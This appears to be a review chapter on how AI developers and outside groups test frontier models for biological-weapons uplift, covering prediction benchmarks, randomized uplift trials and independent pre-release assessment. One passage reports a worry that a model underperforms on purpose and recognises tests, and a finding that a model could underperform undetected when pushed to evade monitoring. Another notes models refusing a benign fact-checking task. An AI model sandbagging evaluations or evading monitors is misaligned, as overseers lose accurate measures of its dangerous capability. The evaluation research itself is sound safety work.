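OpenAI uses question sets to judge whether a model reaches its "High" level. For its "Critical" level, which concerns experts and novel pathogens, it asks models to predict the outcomes of experiments. Unpublished results suit this best, because they can't be in a model's training data as long as the scientists keep them private.

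In September 2026, OpenAI introduced three tests that use unpublished data from outside scientists. It also kept an older test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics.

- AAV packaging is the older test. AAV is a virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. The model receives 5,000 variants of the virus's outer shell, with measurements of how well each one packages its DNA, and predicts the results for 1,100 more.
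- SHP2 is the human protein mentioned in the opening section. Velocity Bio, a company that develops laboratory tests for drug discovery, measured the effects of 411 single changes to it. The model sees about half of the results and predicts the rest.
- The cell-entry test draws on an academic study of proteins from three bat coronaviruses and receptor proteins from 35 mammals. The researchers used particles that cannot reproduce and introduced no new mutations. The model predicts and ranks results that it has not seen.
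- In the co-evolution test, the model follows a virus that infects bacteria, along with small rings of bacterial DNA called plasmids, as they evolve together over 30 days. After each day's data it predicts which mutations will appear next.

Scientists have already published a lot about SHP2. OpenAI left the well-studied variants out of the set the model had to predict so that knowledge of the literature would help less.

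GPT-6 Astra fell short of all four thresholds.

| Test | Measure | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | – |
| SHP2 | Average R² | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cell entry | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Co-evolution | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | – | 13.13 | 12.58 |

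The scores use different scales, so distances to the threshold are not comparable across rows. Rank correlation is 1 when the model ranks all the variants correctly and 0 when its ranking is unrelated to the real one. On AAV packaging, a simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288. GPT-6 Astra's score is about three-quarters of the way from 0.288 to the threshold.

R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions account for. Within a single data set, an R² of 0.40 implies an ordinary correlation of at least 0.63 (the square root of 0.40). GPT-6 Astra's predictions may therefore have been more accurate for SHP2, where it scored 0.40, than for AAV, where it scored 0.528, although the SHP2 predictions fell further below the threshold.

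Negative log-likelihood falls as the model gives a higher probability to the mutations that actually occur. If OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over those mutations, the helpful-only version would have to give them about 24 times as much probability on average (e³·¹⁸) to get from 12.58 to the threshold of 9.40. On that reading, it is much further from the threshold here than GPT-6 Astra is on AAV packaging.

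Refusals do not seem to explain the low scores. The helpful-only version scored slightly higher than the standard one on two tests and 0.05 lower on SHP2. That gap is half the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on SHP2, so small gains on this test may not mean much.

OpenAI based the thresholds for its question sets on the scores of scientists who took them. It could not do the same for the prediction tests, for which it reports no human scores. For the three new prediction tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The co-evolution threshold also uses a statistical baseline drawn from the genes and positions that mutated repeatedly in other runs of the experiment. For AAV packaging, OpenAI followed guidance from experts inside and outside the company.

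OpenAI says that setting the thresholds is difficult, calls its approach preliminary and expects to change it. The threshold of 0.60 on SHP2 is an informed judgment about what score should cause concern. If specialists with the same data and software scored 0.35, GPT-6 Astra's 0.40 would be more concerning, because it would exceed their score while remaining below the threshold.

OpenAI has continued to use all four tests, including on its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-6. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes small net progress on the Critical tests in the next release and a slight decline on the High tests.

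### Exploratory tests in the GPT-6.2 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess Critical capability from additional assessments included for information. Turner highlights three new exploratory tests in the biology chapter, which cover parts of research that the four prediction tests leave out.

Bio-Probe tests whether a model can judge which hypotheses are worth pursuing. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly. The model receives the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. This is closer to a scientist's judgement than predicting thousands of similar measurements, but 21 results is a small sample. If each result gave one yes-or-no question, someone guessing by coin toss would get 15 or more right about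 4 percent of the time. A set this small could identify a very good forecaster but could not reliably measure a modest improvement between models.

In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to develop a new computational method for a problem such as predicting what an enzyme does or how stable a protein is. OpenAI scores the method's accuracy on unseen results separately from its novelty, since neither guarantees the other. OpenAI tests for scientific creativity because it could lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody has anticipated, so nobody could have written a specific test for them.

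Sequitur Research ran the simulated laboratory project mentioned in the opening section. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms and plan two stages of checks on its findings. It also had to operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for this test.

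The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so success would be weak evidence of what a person could do in a poorly equipped room. A simulation also contains only the faults its designers thought of. The set-up is plausible, though. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the much older GPT-5 to a real automated laboratory, where the system cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent.

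In a less structured exercise, OpenAI had two leading experts in pandemic science use a helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra to see whether it would come up with ideas for new biological threats. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. But OpenAI had told them to use short, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might. The Critical level concerns experts, who would ask much better questions, so this result is only weak evidence of what the model could do for them.

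### What a low score rules out

OpenAI takes GPT-6 Astra's low scores on the prediction tests as a sign that the model's dangerous capability is limited. This inference is sound only if the hazardous work requires the tested skill, the model did as well as it could, and the threshold is set correctly.

On SHP2, GPT-6 Astra's predictions left more than half of the variation unexplained, even when the model had about half of the results to learn from, so a scientist could not have used the predictions in place of the measurements. If the model is no better at harder problems of the same kind, anyone relying on it would still have to make and test many candidates, which takes time, equipment and trained staff.

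It is much less certain whether the hazardous work requires these skills. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored zero on one of the two tests that OpenAI was retiring, in which a model had to pick which of five similar proteins binds to a target. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence of binding, across five targets, for proteins designed by GPT-6 models. The two tasks differ because a designer can propose many proteins and needs only some of them to work. Even so, the zero did not mean that these models were unable to design binding proteins.

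Test results might also understate what a model can do. Mowshowitz worries that GPT-6.2 Astra may be underperforming on purpose, partly because it shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, but that does not show that deliberate underperformance occurred in the biology tests. Testers might also miss abilities that better prompts, more time or additional training could bring out, so OpenAI treats all its results as a lower bound.

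Low scores for an agent working alone may also underestimate what it could do with an expert. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, has 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. The agent is given the evidence available at the time of a decision and has to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41 percent of the criteria. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative.

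The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint, they found that the agents already had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could often supply such a hint, and OpenAI's Critical level partly concerns what a model could do for such a scientist.

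## Trials of whether people do better with a model

Uplift trials directly measure how well a person and a model do together, which the model's score alone doesn't show. The person can supply hints like those in Gamow Labs' benchmark, but can also ask poor questions or follow bad advice.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign participants to one of two groups. The control group works with ordinary resources, usually the internet. The other group has the same resources plus one or more language models. Both attempt the same tasks, and graders score the results without knowing who had a model. The difference between the groups' scores is called the uplift. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may be more able or more persistent than people who don't.

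A benchmark has no control group, so it can't show how much a model adds to what people could already do. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) makes measuring this gain a design principle because the internet already contains a good deal of hazardous information. It also argues that testers need human participants because people tailor their prompts, correct a model's mistakes and ask follow-up questions, none of which happens when a model answers a fixed set of questions.

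"Uplift" can refer to quite different measurements. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label for such studies because the word doesn't specify the design, the quantity measured or the direction of the effect. Some of the trials below score written plans, others score answers to questions, and one scores work at a laboratory bench, so a twofold gain in one trial is not equivalent to a twofold gain in another.

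Laboratory trials are slow. The largest one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author's account published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Time was a bigger obstacle than money, as the trial's cost fell between those the account gives for two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but a trial needs new participants and weeks of their time. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

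### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

The first studies asked people to research and write, which is much quicker than laboratory work. For a study published in January 2024, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Each participant completed five research tasks covering different stages of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Outside specialists graded the answers on a ten-point scale.

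With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and average completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the uplift as mild at most. Each of the four groups had about 25 people, so the study could detect only very large effects.

OpenAI gave the experts, but not the students, a research version of GPT-4 that answered hazardous questions directly. Refusals may therefore account for some of the difference between the two groups' gains, so the experts' larger gain doesn't show that expertise helps people get more out of a model.

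RAND ran a similar exercise in which 15 teams planned attacks, with or without a language model available in the summer of 2023. RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. These two studies were the main public evidence from trials for about two years, while models improved greatly.

### The laboratory trial of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest trial of novices in a physical laboratory. It had 153 participants, compared with ten or fewer in earlier hands-on studies. All were from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half were studying a subject related to biology.

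The trial ran from June to August 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone, with low-risk materials, on five tasks that represent skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing AAV, a virus used in gene therapy that cannot replicate by itself. The last was measuring an amount of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no procedure, and had to work out which equipment and materials to use. They could try as often as they liked.

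All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to a group. The 77 people in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The researchers blocked language models for the 76 people in the internet group and prevented both groups from asking outsiders for help.

The preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Three more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio to 1.38.

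In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with models and 12 percent without. At the predicted rate, about 21 people in the model group would have finished, but only four did. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model. They may still have been right about the relative benefit, because their forecast implies that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, a ratio inside the trial's confidence interval.

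Low success rates also left the trial with much less statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) than planned. The researchers had aimed for 90 percent, but Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

The results for individual tasks are more favourable to the models. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, lists the success rates in a plain account titled *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

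| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing AAV | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest, in growing cells, came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of the model group succeeded at that task, compared with 63 percent of the other group, a significant difference. This comparison deserves somewhat less weight because it excludes people who dropped out, whose reasons for leaving may have depended on their group. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

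Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. More people in the model group than in the other group completed 21 of them, all but the final step of assembling DNA. Models seem to have helped people start tasks and get further through them, even on tasks they did not help people finish.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model to get a single estimate. It suggests that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that access helps at all is about 86 percent. They chose this analysis after seeing that success rates were low, so it is weaker evidence than a test they had specified in advance. The best reading of the trial is that access gives a modest benefit, but no benefit and a doubling of the chance of success both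 remain possible.

### Why the models did not help more

These models had outperformed specialists on benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, scored higher than 94 percent of virologists on the VCT. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike the experts who write benchmark questions, may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer.

The participants' behaviour fits this explanation. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to check whether cells look healthy. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people in the model group came to think the models helped them less, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped. Those who used models more heavily did no better at growing cells.

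A reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND complicates the view, held by many commentators, that the result shows hands-on skill is the real barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Participants in that task had to choose the right materials before starting bench work, and they could do this entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench.

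But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. The notebooks show that only 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and four of those chose an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41 percent) did. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice.

If all 60 people who requested any materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 of the 77 (32 percent) would have completed the task, compared with 18 percent in the internet group. This is an upper estimate, because people who made the right choices were probably also more careful in the lab. Even so, bad advice may have hidden a substantial benefit. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could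 do with a current model. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

### Novices on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) found a much larger effect than the laboratory trial published the same month. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, including the VCT, HPCT and ABC-Bench, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts working without models on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline.

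The models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so the difference between the two results probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

The 4.16 figure makes the improvement sound larger than it was. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to about 17 percent, so novices with models still got most of the answers wrong. Those averages give a ratio of only about 3.4, so the published multiplier probably comes from a statistical model. Several of the sets also use the all-or-nothing scoring described in the section on question sets, which turns a moderate difference in knowledge into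 a large ratio.

The number of participants was also small. Ten people with no science background did all the written sets, switching between working with a model and without one, and 47 people with programming experience did the coding tasks. Comparing each of the ten with themselves makes good use of a small sample, but the results still depend heavily on how those ten people worked.

Models alone often outscored novices who had access to them. Some participants must have ignored good answers or led the models to change them. A developer who looks only at a trial like this one could therefore underestimate what a more skilled user would get from the same model.

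Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. That may no longer be true. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his 2026 review of biosecurity benchmarks, nearly every model he tried refused at some point, so he checked the facts himself.

### Developers' own trials

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. The institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, was probably counting only recent models, since it gave OpenAI no credit for its 2024 study.

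Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 had groups of eight to ten people, who spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed marking scheme. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement with Claude as notable, and it contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to the model.

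Outsiders could not judge how alarming the result was, because Anthropic had published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic had set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the control group's performance, which was 25 percent. That puts the threshold at 125 percent, which can be reached only if the scale goes above 100. Withholding the marking scheme might prevent misuse, but it is hard to see how publishing the range could do harm.

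Anthropic has continued to run trials, listing two in biology in a February 2026 system card and two more in April for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology procedures and one on catastrophic scenarios. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the April card, participants in the virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, compared with earlier averages of 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. No one in the Mythos group produced a complete procedure. In the other trial, the graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

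Fewer errors suggest real progress, but participants did worse with the newer of the two Opus models. A difference of about one error could therefore easily be due to who took part.

Amazon published a much larger trial in July 2026, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 527 people to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. About 140 of them worked on biology. They had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The model was unreleased.

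The trial had three groups. One used only the internet, another had the model from the start, and the third wrote a plan with the internet and then revised it the next day with the model. Gupta and colleagues could therefore measure separately whether the model helped people create a plan and whether it helped them improve one. They counted uplift as material only if both comparisons were statistically significant and the gain was at least a tenth of the scale. Requiring significance in both comparisons makes a false alarm less likely, but a model that helped only people starting from scratch would not meet the criterion.

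The trial found no material uplift in biology. Only the radiological plans met the criterion. Yet graders rated the scientific instruction in 19 percent of the model-assisted biology plans as equal to an expert's or better, nearly twice the share that Gupta and colleagues had set as a warning level. That rating alone would have looked like evidence of danger, but comparing scores with the control group showed that the model had not made the plans materially better than those people wrote with a search engine.

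Amazon then trained the model further on the radiological problem, updated its filters and repeated the test. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A trial of written plans takes days, so a developer can rerun one before release, as Amazon did. But nobody carries out the plans, so the graders have to estimate whether each one would work, and laboratory tests might show that some of those estimates are wrong.

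### How far the trials bear on real-world risk

Epoch AI reviewed developers' biological tests in June 2025, shortly before the laboratory trial began. It concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Most did not cover physical skill at the bench or access to a well-equipped laboratory, two obstacles that sceptics emphasise. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, because the same tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

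These two conclusions are compatible. The evidence is too weak to prove either that a model is dangerous, which some people require before restricting it, or that it is safe, which others require before releasing it. A test score cannot settle their disagreement over whether to restrict or release a model when neither has been proved.

The laboratory trial tested only the first of the sceptics' obstacles. It gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so it did not test whether a model would help someone obtain one. Epoch AI had described two opposing biases in this kind of trial, and nobody knows which is larger. It warned that the set-up could make uplift look larger than it would be in practice. It also expected uplift to look smaller because real attackers would have more time and determination than volunteers. Participants in this trial had 156 hours and received hourly pay, with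 a bonus for completing the study.

Turner's review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, is mainly about the gap between what evaluations measure and an estimate of actual risk. Such an estimate requires knowing how many people might attempt an attack, how far they would get without a model, how much a model would change that, and how likely someone would be to stop them. The VCT measures none of these directly. The laboratory trial provides numbers for the second and third, but only for a few benign tasks that participants did separately, without having to combine them into a single project.

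The co-author who wrote METR's account still considers the result very informative, partly because it led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The baseline may prove more useful than the comparison, because experts had disagreed about how well novices would do without AI, and later trials can now start from a measured rate. If a future trial found that models raised success by 15 percentage points, for example, that effect would be much easier to interpret.

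A small trial will usually miss a moderate effect, however, so the absence of a significant difference is not reliable evidence that a model is safe. A developer who treated it as sufficient would approve nearly any model by keeping its trials small. The confidence interval is a better guide. For the laboratory trial it extends to 2.62, and multiplying the internet group's success rate by that amount would raise it from about 7 percent to about 17 percent. Statistics cannot determine whether society could accept an increase of that size in a dangerous skill.

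The delay is just as serious a problem. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and participants had access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in its last few weeks. The results appeared six months after the final session. METR's account proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, separately from any release. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show how far those benchmark scores could be trusted. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing several models at once adds little to the total.

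The proposal depends on developers being able to strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a large effect. A company can do this while the model runs only on its own servers, but not once it has published the model for anyone to download. Safeguards also take months to build, so METR urges companies to develop them before a trial shows that they are necessary.

Trials with experts would be harder still. Specialists are harder to recruit than students, and original research has no fixed procedure against which to judge success. Such trials are increasingly needed because Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with a basic technical background, and now asks mainly whether they could replace or speed up expert researchers. In September 2026, MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, urged the company to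 expand its evaluations with human participants and to work with outside bodies on new tests of whether models could replace or speed up experts.

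## Independent tests before and after release

An outside evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access, usually for a few weeks at most. After release, anyone with an account can test the model, but only in the form the developer offers, with its filters on. Testing before release lets the developer fix problems before customers use the model. Repeated testing after release shows whether the model's protections have changed.

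A developer can invite outside evaluators to confirm its own results, apply methods it did not choose, and supply expertise it lacks (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). How much the evaluators learn depends heavily on which versions of the model the developer gives them.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later, on 17 November, and SecureBio published its findings on 2 December, about two weeks after the release.

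SecureBio tested the model in all three configurations described in the opening section. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project overview from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), distinguishes testing an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and the effect of AI on human performance. SecureBio's assessment covered all of these except human performance.

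The early version had almost no trained refusals, and this showed on SecureBio's harder DNA-screening task. With the filters off, it refused only 2.1 percent of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused them all. The new model sometimes replaced the hazardous sequence with a harmless one and continued with the task. SecureBio thinks this reduces the direct risk, but that someone could still apply the help to a harmful case. The updated version refused every request, as the three production configurations had throughout.

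SecureBio noticed the early version's low refusal rate because it had run the same task on earlier models. Without those results, a 2.1 percent refusal rate might have looked like a normal result of switching off the filters. But OpenAI's trained refusals had not always been so thorough. In April, according to SecureBio, GPT-5.5 with its filters off fully or partly refused only 23 percent of attempts at an older version of the task.

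The perfect score after the update is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the model would never help. If 2.1 percent is a simple share of requests, SecureBio must have made at least 47, the smallest number for which one refusal rounds to 2.1 percent. If it also made 47 requests of the updated version, a model that helped 6 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of refusing all of them.

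It is also unclear how far the repair extends, because SecureBio retested the model on the same task that had revealed the fault. A model that had learned to recognise only this kind of request would score as well as one that had regained its caution across biology. Testing with related requests that OpenAI had never seen would distinguish between the two. But SecureBio had only a week between receiving the updated versions and delivering its final report, and if it had found a second fault, OpenAI would have had four days to fix it.

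### What refusals hid in GPT-5.5

The GPT-5.5 assessment was shorter and covered fewer versions. SecureBio had access to two early versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, both with their filters off and their trained refusals in place. The refusals barely affected results on the question sets, because the newer version refused less than 5 percent of the questions in each. They had a much larger effect in longer tasks and in conversation.

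One of the longer evaluations was ABLE, whose nine tasks make up a protein-design project with dual-use potential. An agent has to plan the work, find a protein's structure, choose and run design software, and pick the best results. GPT-5.5 often refused on most of the tasks, and every run of one task contained a refusal. SecureBio ran the tasks at least 20 times, twice as often as for other models, but few usable runs remained after it excluded the refusals. In those runs, GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models. SecureBio considered it difficult to draw conclusions from so few results.

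Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, also spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions. They assessed how readily the models answered high-risk questions and the extent of their knowledge of dual-use biology.

The three scientists learned more about what the models would disclose than about the extent of their knowledge. The models usually withheld practical detail and offered general direction instead. SecureBio thought these answers would probably be of limited help to novices but might still benefit experienced researchers. The scientists struggled to find the limits of the models' knowledge because the models often refused questions in two of the scientists' specialties, the subjects in which those two could have judged the answers best.

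The conversations revealed behavior that a fixed question set would probably miss. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the newer version proposed experiments that largely matched a real but unpublished follow-up study. It also misread a paper and defended its mistake under further questioning until the scientist pointed it out. Such a confident error could mislead a novice, who would be less likely to notice it.

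SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. It also could not fairly compare the model's refusals with those of GPT-5.4, because GPT-5.4's results included the effects of its filters. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.5's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a serious concern. That judgement was reasonable, but SecureBio could not determine how large the potential was, because it had the model for a week and the model kept refusing.

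For the next assessment, OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The version intended for launch refused the DNA-screening task outright, which is all SecureBio would have seen under April's arrangement. The helpful-only version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded. SecureBio's staff also found that the helpful-only version gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, although a person still had to supply judgement and perspective.

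| Model | Filters off | Helpful-only | Production safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Two versions | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Tested | Tested | Tested after limited release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Early and updated versions | Tested | Three configurations |

Even a thorough pre-release assessment may not describe the model that customers use. In June, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 percent on World Class Biology, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That puts GPT-5.5 at about 59 percent, but the version SecureBio tested in April scored 53.2 percent. OpenAI may have improved the model before release, or SecureBio may have run it differently. The gap is larger than many of the differences between successive models, so readers need to know which version an evaluator tested and how.

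### What makes an evaluator independent

OpenAI decides whether SecureBio can test an unreleased model, which versions it receives and for how long. The AEF-1 standard, which SecureBio helped write, sets minimum conditions for calling such an assessment independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, published the standard on 4 December 2025, according to *Governance*, Transluce's overview of its policy work.

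AEF-1 includes a checklist that evaluators complete for an assessment. One condition is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Another is that the evaluator disclosed any relevant conflicts of interest. SecureBio has published principles that explain how it applies the standard:

- Access: SecureBio discloses which versions it used for each test. If the access was inadequate for judging some part of a model's capability or safety, it says so in the public report.
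- Funding: It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no money for others. It discloses the arrangement either way, and no payment depends on the results.
- Control of the write-up: It chooses its own methods, interprets the results itself and can publish its own report alongside the developer's. If it later finds an error or changes its mind, it publishes a correction.
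- Redaction: The developer sees the report before publication and can ask for confidential business information to come out. It cannot remove results because they are unfavourable.

SecureBio also withholds hazardous material on its own initiative. When it does, it states whether the omission materially affects the conclusions. Readers have to trust that statement because they cannot see what was removed.

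In the GPT-6.2 Astra assessment, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio decided how to test it. This division is sensible because the developer knows its model best, and an evaluator who uses the model badly will underestimate its abilities. The published report includes the embarrassing 2.1 percent result, so the limits on redaction seem to have worked. But OpenAI had fixed the problem by then, which made the finding easier for both sides to publish. SecureBio's report that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66 percent of high-risk requests is stronger evidence of independence, because it concerned safeguards already in use.

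Critics doubt that such rules are enough. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that the companies select. This is an overstatement, because governments also test models and anyone can test a released one, but it does describe pre-release work like SecureBio's. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Brundage (2026) similarly writes that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

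In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's twelve members have close financial and personal ties to the AI industry. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), looks for gaps in AEF-1. The checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but does not specifically cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

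Bak-Coleman cites a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the question about simultaneous employment was correctly answered "No". METR disclosed the talks publicly. AEF-1's general rule on conflicts covers such a case, but it lets the evaluator decide what is relevant. A specific question would leave less room for a convenient judgement.

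Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company Anthropic had invested in the year before, as one of its assessors. The public announcements do not indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. These gaps in the rules are not evidence that a conflict of interest distorted any particular result.

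The prospect of future access is harder to regulate. SecureBio assessed at least four OpenAI models in 2026, and OpenAI could respond to a harsh report on one by not inviting SecureBio to test the next. Even if a developer made no threat, an evaluator could soften a judgement without being fully aware of it, and no checklist would reveal that.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) calls for all leading developers to embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the company with the same access as its highly privileged employees. The evaluators could speak directly to the board and publish their findings after a time-limited check for sensitive material, and their funding would continue after an unflattering report. The letter also says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

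Embedding evaluators would solve the problem of a one-week test, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over their access, notes or records could undermine their independence. It suggests rotating evaluators so that they do not become too familiar with the company. Rotation could make changes between models harder to notice, however. SecureBio recognised the fall in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals because it had tested the earlier models, so a new evaluator would need those results and the same test.

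### Government testing

Government evaluators do not depend on developers for income. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been building its testing team since November 2023. Its purpose, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. AISI designs and runs its own evaluations, but like SecureBio, it relies on developers for access to models before release, as in its joint test of o1 with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

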